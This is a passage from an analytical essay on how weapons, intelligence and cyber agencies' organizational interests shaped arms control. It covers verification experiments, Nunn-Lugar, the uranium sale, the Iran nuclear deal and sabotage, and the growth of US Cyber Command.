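Weapons laboratories could also get work from verification. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had not approved it. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan had all maintained that the United States could not be certain from a distance whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

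American negotiators insisted on Corrtex, a method developed at Los Alamos. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculate the explosion's power from how fast the spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Soviet negotiators preferred distant seismic stations. American officials said that a seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons might mean anything from 75 to 300. They put Corrtex's error at about 30 percent, which narrows the range to roughly 115 to 195. Critics replied that seismic stations could do nearly as well once the two countries had calibrated them on explosions of known size.

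The governments agreed to compare methods on each other's tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls it the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together. American participants were often surprised at how well it went, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an American who took part in the negotiations, covers tension among the test site's workers and the intelligence agents in both delegations.

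The experiment let the two sides agree on verification, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The laboratories had cooperated on a limit that let them keep testing, and one of their own instruments was a means of enforcing it. We can therefore learn little from their cooperation about whether inspection work would have led them to accept a ban.

The treaty also gave OSIA a mission, but Soviet and then Russian teams monitored only two American tests before the 1992 moratorium. An agency that monitors permitted tests has a small stake in the tests continuing. OSIA does not seem to have resisted the moratorium, though it was getting much more work elsewhere at the time.

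### Nunn-Lugar

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left behind 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and a nuclear arsenal spread across four new countries, according to the U.S. Department of War. In November 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the United States pay to secure and destroy the weapons. A plan to send $1 billion of defense money as general aid had collapsed a few weeks earlier. Nunn and Lugar presented their plan as a defense measure, and the Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8.

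The law let the Pentagon take up to $400 million from its existing programs but provided no new money, so any spending on dismantling Soviet missiles reduced the budget for something else. The department moved slowly under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and two years later it had spent only a small part of the authorized amount. Congress then gave the program its own line in the defense budget, and the Pentagon began to advocate for it.

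The consent condition predicts this change, but the Pentagon's leadership had also changed. Three of President Clinton's senior appointees there, Les Aspin, William Perry and Ashton Carter, had worked on such ideas before they took office. They would probably have pushed for the program even if it had still competed with the military services for money.

Congress also told the Pentagon to use American technology and companies where it could. American contractors supplied cranes, cutting tools and secure containers, which won the program support in the United States but annoyed Russian officials. The worst project was a plant to dispose of rocket fuel. It cost nearly $100 million, but Russia used the fuel for space launches instead.

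The program cost less than $3 billion in its first seven years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*. By 2013 it had helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 ICBMs, 680 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Deactivating a warhead only means removing it from its missile or bomber. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* complained in the program's early years that it had become "a Pentagon bureaucracy" without achieving its central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. Russia dismantled the warheads itself, in plants closed to Americans, and the START treaty would have required many of the missiles to be eliminated anyway. The better argument for the program is that American money helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up all their nuclear weapons, which they had done by the end of 1996.

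### Warheads into reactor fuel

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy probably earned more from disarmament than any other weapons organization. In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for 20,000 warheads, and sell it over 20 years as fuel for American power stations.

Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reactor fuel is 4 to 5 percent. Mixing one tonne of weapons uranium with 29.5 tonnes of uranium at 1.5 percent, the level that Russian plants used, makes 30.5 tonnes of fuel at 4.4 percent, since (0.90 + 29.5 × 0.015) / 30.5 is about 0.044. At that rate, 500 tonnes of weapons uranium yield about 15,250 tonnes of fuel. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* that the actual total was 15,200 tonnes.

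The recipe created work for the ministry. Thomas Neff, the American researcher who proposed the sale in 1991, wanted Russian plants to do the mixing so that it would employ as many people there as possible. The plants also had to make the 1.5 percent uranium by enriching leftovers again. This limited an unwanted isotope in the fuel, but the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, also had factories that the state could no longer afford to run, and he gave the plan his full support. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that the sale brought Russia up to $17 billion and supplied almost 3 percent of the federal government's revenue in 1999.

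That year, nationalists in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, called a hearing on withdrawing from the agreement, which they said sold a strategic reserve for a fraction of its worth. Representatives of the atomic energy, foreign and defense ministries all defended the agreement, and the Duma rejected the proposal to withdraw. This account comes from the winning side, since Rybachenkov was the Foreign Ministry's witness and Pavlov was a former atomic ministry official. The hearing is still an unusually clear case of a weapons organization publicly defending a disarmament agreement that paid it.

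The resistance came from American companies. Uranium producers and a union of enrichment workers had complained in 1991 that the Soviet Union was selling uranium too cheaply, and the next year the Commerce Department began to demand a deposit of 116 percent on imports. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) describes seven years of negotiations to get around this obstacle. The American uranium industry had fewer than 1,200 workers and met less than 10 percent of the country's needs, but it could use trade law and its allies in Congress. This fits Olson's pattern, since the sale brought a small benefit to everyone and a large cost to a few. Russia went unpaid for about a third of the fuel's value, and deliveries stopped for more than six months before a new agreement in March 1999 allowed the sale to continue.

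Rosatom, the state corporation that replaced the ministry, refused to extend the sale beyond 2013. It said Russia's own nuclear industry would need the remaining uranium. By then it could also sell fuel directly to American power companies, and already had contracts worth about $6 billion.

### Paying the scientists

The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not have to sell their knowledge abroad. *Our Own Worst Enemy* (Weiner, 2011) examined four American programs of this kind. According to the summary of its findings in *Book Review* (Fedchenko, 2012), the feared mass departure of weapons experts never happened, though a significant minority thought it proper to sell their expertise. Far fewer scientists moved to new work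 than the donors had intended, partly because each American department shaped its program around work it already did.

American laboratories had a stake in the grants too. GAO found in 1999 that only 37 percent of the money spent on one Energy Department program had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union, while American national laboratories had kept about half. Some of the scientists who received grants still worked on weapons part of the time, so the money may have helped keep open the institutes that the donors hoped to shrink. But it also gained Americans access to the former Biopreparat institutes that took grants, while the military institutes did not let them in. Fedchenko credits the programs with making the two countries more open with each other.

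On August 11, 2010, Russia's president signed a decree withdrawing from the science center. The government gave no reason. Some experts, according to Fedchenko, point to an old complaint that grants to individual scientists took control of the money away from institute directors. That would support Wilson's view that agency heads value autonomy. In the 1990s the directors were too short of money to refuse the arrangement, but oil revenue had since restored the state budget, so they would be better off without the agreement than they would have been then. Russia also let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most joint work on nuclear security in late 2014. Hostility over Ukraine could explain the 2014 decision but not the 2010 decree, which came four months after the Russian and American presidents signed New START.

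### Inspectors and spies

An inspection agency might exaggerate violations to stay needed, or play them down because proof of serious cheating could end the treaty and its inspections. OSIA and DTRA had limited room to do either, since inspectors report what they see and other officials decide whether a country has complied. Doubts about compliance have also grown when inspectors were absent. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report finding that Russia "may have exceeded" New START's warhead limit slightly during parts of 2024. American inspectors had not visited Russian bases for four years.

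Intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to dislike verification. The American Conservative's *When We Were Nuclear Inspectors* recalls that the Soviet Union refused inspections for decades for fear that the inspectors would be spies. The fear had some basis. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An agency may also have to reveal a source or a satellite's abilities to prove that a rival is cheating. But inspectors can see things that satellites can't, such as how many warheads a missile carries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* expects American and Russian intelligence services to miss New START.

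### How the treaties ended

| Agreement | Last American inspections or flights | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 2001 | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2020 | The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
| New START | 2020 | It expired in February 2026 |

The INF Treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years. By the time the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty, inspections had been over for 18 years, so the inspectors had no work left to protect.

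The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, is a better test. DTRA helped run the American flights. In 2016 the heads of US Strategic Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency complained about how much Russia learned from its flights over the United States. Defense Secretary James Mattis supported the treaty in 2018, and in 2019 Don Bacon, a Nebraska congressman who had commanded the Air Force wing that flew the American missions, co-sponsored a bill to make withdrawal harder. Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' notice, but the Trump administration disregarded it and left the treaty.

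New START had military support at first. In 2010 General Frank Klotz, who led the command in charge of Air Force bombers and long-range missiles, told reporters that a continuous nuclear dialogue with Russia was "critically important", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. President Obama was promising to modernize the same bombers and missiles, so Klotz's command stood to gain from modernization as well as inspections. The two countries made 18 inspection visits a year until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that President Trump called Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year a "good idea" but never formally answered it.

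In his March 2026 testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, the department's arms control chief, DiNanno (2026), said that even if an extension of the treaty had been possible, he would have explained why it no longer served the country. His main objections were that it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's. Someone in his job might have been expected to defend the treaty, but DiNanno is a political appointee and has little to lose if arms control shrinks, since he also oversees work on terrorism, drugs and arms sales, with a combined budget of $9.1 billion. The United States once had a separate agency that worked only on arms control. President Clinton agreed in 1997 to fold it into the State Department, which many people saw as one of the concessions made to win Senate approval for the treaty banning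 chemical weapons.

Generals and inspectors can help a president win the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs. They can do much less to keep it in force, because in practice an American president can withdraw without asking the Senate, and the other country's leader can withdraw too. In late September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

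## The sabotage of Iran's nuclear program and the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from economic sanctions. American and Israeli agencies had been secretly sabotaging the program for years. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), gave the agencies a strong reason to stop, which makes it the closest precedent for a deal that would end a sabotage mission under MAIM.

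Israel did not sign the JCPOA and never considered itself bound by it. But its agencies could expect trouble with Washington if they attacked plants that international inspectors were visiting under the agreement, which the United States had helped negotiate.

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reports directly to the prime minister. A 2026 profile of its former director David Barnea on the Israeli news site Ynet lists sabotaging Iran's nuclear weapons program among the tasks successive prime ministers gave the agency. Israel's Military Intelligence belongs instead to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which have many other enemies to prepare for. The CIA reportedly ran its own operations against the program, but it had many other targets.

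### The campaign before the agreement

The best-known operation used Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Centrifuges are machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has officially confirmed this. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. American officials told the *Times* that the operation had delayed Iran by a year and a half to two years, but outside experts doubted that estimate.

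Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers also killed four men linked to the nuclear program. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The American government denied any part in the killings, and Israel generally declined to comment.

The United States also prepared a much larger cyberattack, code-named Nitro Zeus, in case talks failed and war followed. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that the targets included Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid, and that thousands of American military and intelligence staff had worked on the plan at some point. The government shelved the plan after the JCPOA. No public evidence shows that the people who prepared it, some of them in the fast-growing US Cyber Command, tried to stop the agreement, though any private objections would probably still be secret.

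Israeli officials disagreed about whether to bomb the program instead of sabotaging it. Between 2010 and 2012, the heads of the Mossad and the IDF jointly opposed plans by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defense Minister Ehud Barak to attack it, according to *Sources*, a November 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post. They thought an attack would throw the region into chaos while Iran was still far from having a weapon. Opposing an attack also suited the Mossad's interests, because its covert campaign was the main alternative to an air strike. That can't explain the opposition of the IDF, whose air force would have carried out the attack.

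### Serving officials and the deal

American intelligence leaders supported the negotiations. In January 2015 senators were considering a bill to impose new sanctions if Iran did not agree to a deal by the end of June. According to Berman's *Contradicting Kerry, Mossad denies it opposes new Iran sanctions*, a senior American official described a standing intelligence assessment that any such bill would cause the talks to collapse.

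CIA Director John Brennan went further in public. At Harvard that April, shortly after negotiators announced an outline of the deal, he said critics who called it a path to a bomb were being "wholly disingenuous" if they knew the facts, as RFE/RL's *CIA Chief Praises Iran Nuclear Deal* reports. The Harvard Crimson adds that he praised the planned inspections and limits on enrichment. The moderator was Graham Allison, whose bureaucratic politics model would not predict such praise from an agency with a sabotage mission. But Brennan had advised President Obama before Obama appointed him, and Obama badly wanted the deal. In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was more measured, telling senators that the JCPOA had lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year.

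The position of Tamir Pardo, who led the Mossad from 2011 to the beginning of 2016, is harder to establish. Netanyahu reportedly tried to cancel Pardo's briefing for six visiting American senators in January 2015 because the Mossad had doubts about the sanctions bill. The Forward's *At Odds Over Iran, Netanyahu Tried To Nix Mossad Briefing* says the briefing went ahead after Senator Bob Corker threatened to abandon the trip. Pardo told the senators that new sanctions would be like "throwing a grenade" into the talks, and Secretary of State John Kerry cited the remark as a warning against the bill.

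The Mossad then published a rare denial. According to Berman, the agency acknowledged that Pardo had used the word "grenade" but said he meant a temporary crisis, after which talks would resume on better terms for the West. It also said that he opposed the terms then under negotiation. The Mossad answers to the prime minister and could hardly have said anything else, so the denial is weak evidence of what Pardo believed. It does show that the agency's official position in 2015 was against the emerging deal.

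Military Intelligence gave Israel's leaders a written assessment of the deal that summer. According to Ynet, the agency expected Iran to have no nuclear weapons for several years and thought the deal might restrain Iranian attacks on Israeli targets. But it judged that the risks, including a regional arms race and Iran's new respectability, were greater than the benefits.

Some American commentators still presented it as a revolt against Netanyahu. Kramer, in *Does Israeli intelligence favor the Iran deal?*, called this "polemical and politicized nonsense" and quoted the intelligence correspondent Yossi Melman, who found that almost no serving expert thought the agreement was good. Their assessments ranged from "awful" to "we can live with it". A *Haaretz* journalist alleged that the heads of Military Intelligence had concealed their own analysts' more favorable views. Kramer answered that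 nobody knew how many such analysts there were. The published evidence supports his view that the serving agencies did not endorse the deal, but a list of its benefits would have given little support to Netanyahu's claim that it was a historic mistake.

The most favorable public statement about the agreement by a serving Israeli officer came from Gadi Eisenkot, the IDF's chief of staff. In a January 2016 speech (Eisenkot 2016, *The Challenges Facing the Israel Defense Forces, 2015–2016*), he called the agreement a "strategic turning point" with many risks but also opportunities. He expected the nuclear threat to decline over the next three to five years because the deal dismantled some of Iran's equipment and increased supervision. He also warned that planning for the worst case was as dangerous as planning for the best.

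Eisenkot was publicly playing down the threat from Iran, which had been the IDF's main concern for a decade and had justified much of its spending. But he described Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms, as the most serious threat, and fighting it would need most of the army. In *Israel's Iran Policies After the Nuclear Deal*, Kaye cites a former defense official who said some of the general staff thought Iran had already taken up too much money and attention. The agreement therefore let the IDF move resources to work that its commanders considered more urgent.

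The Mossad had less to gain. Yossi Cohen, who had been Netanyahu's national security adviser, replaced Pardo as its director in January 2016 and argued publicly that Iran was more dangerous after the agreement than before.

### The retired security chiefs

Many of Netanyahu's best-known critics no longer held office. In August 2015 dozens of retired generals and security officials signed a petition urging him to accept the deal as a "fait accompli". AFP's *Ex-security chiefs to Netanyahu* lists two former heads of Israel's domestic security service and a former deputy head of the Mossad among the signers. The signers also wanted special American military assistance, according to The Forward. Efraim Halevy, a former Mossad director, said that the deal would block Iran's path to a bomb for at least a decade. Benny Gantz, who had retired as chief of staff that February, thought the negotiators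 could have done better but refused "to get hysterical".

This was less of a rebellion than it looked. Kramer describes much of it as "resigned acquiescence" by people who disliked the deal but thought fighting Obama over it was pointless. One former official told Kaye that 500 of 600 former generals and officials agreed with Netanyahu about Iran. Israeli politicians from nearly every party also disliked the deal.

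Netanyahu tried to persuade the US Congress, which had 60 days to review the agreement, to reject it, but he failed. Israel's agencies lacked the public standing to add much to his campaign and, it seems, did not want to. Defense minister Moshe Yaalon had said the agreement was built on lies, but a month after Congress let it stand, he called it "a given".

Secret work continued under the agreement. In October 2015 Herzl Halevi, the head of Military Intelligence, said Israel was already in a "technological war" with Iran in which "our engineers are fighting theirs". In 2016, according to The Washington Institute, he publicly acknowledged that Iran's nuclear program was limited for the coming years.

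### The archive and the American withdrawal

At the end of January 2018 the Mossad removed about half a ton of documents and discs on Iran's past nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran. Netanyahu displayed some of them on television on April 30 and said they proved that Iran had lied and that the JCPOA was based on the lie. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement eight days later.

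The documents mainly described a weapons project that Iran had largely halted in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had already reported the project in 2015. The archive added detail and showed that Iran had kept its weapons records while denying it had ever had a weapons program. Defenders of the deal replied that a country's past lies are a reason to keep inspectors there. Inspectors later used leads from the archive to find traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, so the documents the Mossad took were useful for verification as well as for attacking the agreement.

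The archive probably wasn't decisive in the American withdrawal. Trump had promised to undo the deal in his 2016 campaign, and on January 12, 2018, almost three weeks before the operation in Tehran, he said he would not waive the sanctions again unless European governments agreed to change the terms. New Lines Magazine's *Why Israel (Sort of) Misses the Iran Deal* recounts Netanyahu's later private boast that "we convinced the U.S. president" to leave, but he was judging his own influence. Ynet cites his use of the archive as an example of a prime minister exploiting the Mossad's prestige for politics, which is easier because Israel has no law defining the agency's powers.

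In 2026, unnamed officials told The Jerusalem Post that the Mossad's leaders had also favored persuading the United States to leave the deal in 2018, while the IDF had preferred to keep the limits until close to 2024, when some of them would expire. JTA's *Israeli Defense Officials Oppose Changing Iran Deal* had already relayed a report in September 2017 that the defense establishment disagreed with Netanyahu's demand that Trump scrap or revise the deal. In 2021 the Mossad's outgoing deputy head conceded that the policy had failed and that "we are back to the same place".

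The CIA continued to find that Iran was complying with the deal under the directors Trump appointed. Mike Pompeo, the first of them, had fought the deal in Congress, yet in April 2018 he told senators he had seen no evidence that Iran was breaking it. In January 2019, eight months after Trump withdrew from the deal, Pompeo's successor, Gina Haspel, testified that Iran was still technically complying, and Trump called his intelligence chiefs naive.

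### Sabotage during the talks

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin the agreement, won the presidency that November. On November 27 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's weapons work. In April 2021, five days after talks on reviving the agreement opened in Vienna, another explosion cut the power at Natanz, and in June someone attacked a factory near Tehran that made centrifuge parts. Israel did not officially claim these attacks, but in a television interview just after he retired, Cohen hinted that his agency had played a part in some of them.

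One defense of the campaign is that it gave diplomacy time to work. Stuxnet fits this defense quite well, because the sanctions that brought Iran to negotiate took years to take effect, and American officials hoped sabotage would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran in the meantime. An agency with this aim should hold back once talks make progress. No comparable killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist came to light between 2012 and 2020, which includes the negotiations and the years of the deal, though the risk of getting caught could also explain the pause.

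The attacks of 2021 fit this account badly. Two days after the April explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. The JCPOA's limit was 3.67 percent, and weapons use roughly 90 percent. Critics concluded that the sabotage had made a new agreement harder to reach. Iran might have done so anyway, since it had been exceeding the JCPOA's limits since 2019. Still, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran deal results* reported in 2022 that operations under Barnea, Cohen's successor, were going ahead "regardless of the status of the nuclear talks".

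By then the agencies disagreed openly. In June 2022 the head of Military Intelligence, Aharon Haliva, and three other generals reportedly favored a revived deal, while Barnea and the IDF's chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, opposed it. The generals argued that even a bad agreement would give Israel time to prepare a large military attack, according to Fabian's *Military Intelligence backs revived Iran deal, breaking with IDF chief, Mossad*. The Mossad answered that a deal would delay Iran by no more than two and a half years, too little time for the military to prepare, according to Ynet's *Israeli defense officials in two minds*. Neither side proposed giving up the military threat, and Haliva wanted the deal partly because it would help the IDF strengthen that threat.

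The Mossad suspected that someone had publicized the generals' views to influence Yair Lapid, who was about to become prime minister. The Jerusalem Post reported that Barnea then pushed aside less aggressive voices and persuaded Lapid to criticize the American talks publicly. In August, Barnea reportedly called the emerging agreement a "strategic disaster" in closed meetings and said it would not apply to Israel or limit its freedom to act (The Algemeiner's *Mossad Chief Calls ‘Inevitable’ Nuclear Deal a ‘Strategic Disaster’*). The talks failed that autumn, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on terms.

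### From the strikes of 2025 to the talks of 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The Mossad and the IDF both supported the attack. Agents the Mossad had recruited inside Iran struck air defenses and missile units while Israeli aircraft flew in. On June 22, American bombers also attacked three nuclear sites.

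The case for attacking rested partly on a disputed estimate. According to Ynet's profile of Barnea, which relies heavily on people who worked with him, Iran was only months away from being able to make its first nuclear device. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building a weapon, but Trump said she was wrong. Her statement and the estimate could both be true, because a country can have the means to build a bomb without having decided to build one.

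The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran was then known to be running, but also ended inspections there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 and that no inspector has seen. With inspectors shut out, governments depend more on intelligence agencies, including those that took part in the attacks, to tell them what remains.

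On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its top leader, starting a wider war. The Mossad and the IDF both supported a major operation but disagreed about its purpose. Barnea wanted to overthrow the Iranian government and had created a directorate for that goal in 2021, but the IDF doubted that it was achievable.

When the United States and Iran came close to an agreement in June, nearly all of the IDF and the Mossad opposed it, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF, Mossad wanted tougher Iran deal targeting missiles, proxies, sanctions*. Officers in both organizations complained that the deal left out the missiles and allied militias they dealt with every day. Some Mossad officials, and fewer in the IDF, also believed that continued sanctions would bring down the Iranian government within a year.

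Indirect talks were still going on in November, and Trump said on November 9 that he would hold off on new strikes. A few days later the Mossad's new director, Roman Gofman, went to Washington and advocated a joint attack, according to two people cited in Cornwell's *Israeli spy chief lobbied for joint Iran strikes on US visit* (2026). Sources close to the Mossad had denied similar reports about him earlier that month. If the later account is right, it is the clearest case of a serving Mossad director lobbying a foreign government for an attack while that government was negotiating. Haim Tomer, a retired Mossad official, said Iran was edging toward a bomb but he would still prefer a deal to none (Israel National News' *Former Mossad official warns* (2026)).

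Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### Organizational interest or political leadership

If organizational interest explains these positions, agencies that carried out sabotage should have opposed the agreement whoever was in power, but if political leadership explains them, the agencies should have agreed with the president or prime minister they served.

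| Serving official or agency | Position | Political leader's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA under Brennan, 2015 | For the deal | Obama: for | Public |
| Mossad under Pardo, 2015 | Against its terms, but reportedly wary of new sanctions | Netanyahu: against | Public and reported |
| Military Intelligence, 2015 | Some benefits, larger risks | Netanyahu: against | Reported |
| IDF chief Eisenkot, 2016 | Risks and opportunities | Netanyahu: against | Public |
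| Mossad under Cohen, 2018 | For US withdrawal | Netanyahu: for withdrawal | Reported |
| CIA under Haspel, 2019 | Iran was complying | Trump: had left the deal | Public |
| Military Intelligence under Haliva, 2022 | For a revived deal | Bennett: against | Reported |
| IDF chief Kohavi, 2022 | Against a revived deal | Bennett: against | Reported |
| Mossad under Barnea, 2022 | Against a revived deal | Bennett and Lapid: against | Public and reported |

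The simplest version of the organizational-interest explanation does not fit the CIA, which reportedly took part in the sabotage but whose director defended the agreement. The evidence better fits a narrower version, in which agencies resisted the agreement more when sabotaging Iran was more central to their work. The Mossad had the most to lose and was the most consistent opponent. The IDF could use a pause to prepare for other enemies or a bigger attack, and some of its leaders saw merit in the agreement.

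Political leaders determined who ran the agencies. Netanyahu chose Cohen, his adviser, and later picked Gofman, his military secretary, over the three deputies Barnea had proposed. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Netanyahu vs. the Generals* argues that he had purged the security officials who used to restrain him. But Netanyahu had also appointed Pardo. Barnea kept opposing the deal under two other prime ministers and helped to persuade one of them, so he influenced political leaders too. Some army officers thought Barnea was trying to please Netanyahu, but that cannot explain why he opposed the deal while Netanyahu was out of office.

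Neither explanation accounts for the disagreement between Kohavi and Haliva, who served in the same army under the same prime minister. They seem to have disagreed about factual questions, namely how much time Israel would gain from a deal and whether it could use that time.

The retired officials' statements are less helpful than they first appear. After leaving office, Pardo called the American withdrawal a disaster, and several earlier Mossad chiefs described it in similar terms. Retirement freed them from both the agency's interests and the prime minister's authority, so their candor could reflect release from either one. They had also lost access to current intelligence, and some had entered politics against Netanyahu. Barnea was still warning about Iran after he stepped down, so not everyone who leaves the Mossad changes position.

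His record as director also counts against a crude theory of bureaucratic self-interest. He greatly expanded the Mossad's ability to carry out attacks inside Iran, reorganizing the agency over the objections of four division heads, who resigned. But he froze its most ambitious sabotage plan, against the underground plant at Fordow, after Israel and the IDF had spent billions preparing it. One official review had opposed the plan, another was inconclusive, and the army needed its forces for the war in Gaza. The generals were furious because they had kept preparing for the operation. They say nobody told them he had canceled it.

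The United States did offer Israel something like a side payment. In 2016 it promised $38 billion in military aid over ten years, up from $30 billion in the previous agreement, though Israel would probably have received a large package anyway. The money was for aircraft, missile defense and other military equipment, so it went mainly to the IDF, whose chief already saw opportunities in the JCPOA. It did little for the Mossad, whose director wanted the United States to leave the agreement.

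## Offensive cyber organizations and limits on cyber operations

US Cyber Command was new when security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Offensive cyber operations, which enter someone else's computer systems to disrupt, alter or destroy them, were then rare, secret and confined to a few intelligence and military units. The United States and China now keep standing forces for this work and buy tools for it from private companies. The international rules on it are voluntary and leave most of it unrestricted. Agencies protecting their missions would want such rules, but hacking is also hard to limit for technical reasons unrelated to budgets.

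### How Cyber Command grew

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command on June 23, 2009. It started as a branch of US Strategic Command and borrowed people and equipment from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA's director also led Cyber Command, and one officer still holds both jobs. Congress later gave Cyber Command budget and purchasing powers like those of an armed service, and it became a full combatant command in 2018.

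Under President Obama, other departments could delay an offensive cyber operation with a long review. In 2018 President Trump let the defense secretary approve certain operations himself, and the Pentagon adopted a doctrine called "defend forward". The Congressional Research Service describes the doctrine as disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity that falls short of armed conflict. Supporters reason that rivals break in constantly but do too little damage each time to justify a war, so a country that waits for a serious attack steadily loses ground. They conclude that the country's hackers should continually engage the rival's hackers, preferably on the rival's own systems.

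The doctrine of constant contact requires staff every day and has no natural end, whereas a deterrent threat can go unused for years. Richard Harknett, one of the political scientists who developed the doctrine, had been scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command. The doctrine suited the command well, but it may still be right, since Chinese and Russian break-ins had continued through years of American restraint.

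The command also gained autonomy. The *New York Times* reported in June 2019 that the United States had used the new authority to plant malicious code in Russia's power grid, and that officials had hesitated to give Trump the details. Trump denied the story. When President Biden reviewed the delegation of authority in 2022, the State Department wanted more say over operations, but CyberScoop reported that the Pentagon kept most of its freedom.

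Political leaders can still stop offensive cyber operations. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia in 2025, during talks on Ukraine. There is no public sign that the command resisted, though a short pause would have done it little harm.

### Money and staff

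The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service*, GAO (2025), the trade publication MeriTalk, and Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026).

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Cyber Mission Force, the teams that attack and defend networks | 133 teams and about 6,200 people in 2018; up to 14 more teams authorized in 2022 |
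| All Pentagon organizations for cyberspace operations | Almost 440 in 2025, with about 61,000 staff and over 9,500 contractors |
| Pentagon budget for cyberspace | About $15.1 billion for 2026; nearly $20.5 billion requested for 2027 |
| Part of the 2027 request for operations | $7.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion is for Cyber Command |
| Cyber Command's dedicated AI program | $5 million requested for 2026; $138 million for 2027 |

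Many of the 61,000 run or protect the military's own networks, and the government does not publish how many people work on attack.

The AI money would help operators pick targets and plan operations faster, analyze malicious software, and use large language models on classified networks. Budget documents justify it by citing investment by rivals, "particularly China". In the defense law for 2023, Congress had ordered the command to write an AI plan, so the increase may not be simply a bureau taking advantage of a fashionable threat. The command also expects the program's funding to fall to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. A bureau of the kind Niskanen described would be unlikely to forecast such a decline, although agencies often revise these forecasts. The money seems to have arrived before anyone had settled who was in charge of it. "Everyone is doing their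 own 'home brew' thing," an official told Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

Cyber Command's leaders describe their force as too small for the threat. General Joshua M. Rudd, who now runs both the command and the NSA, told senators that his teams were ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, said in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The commanders who request these operations may not have to pay for them, much as government departments in the 1990s asked for more intelligence because it was free to them.

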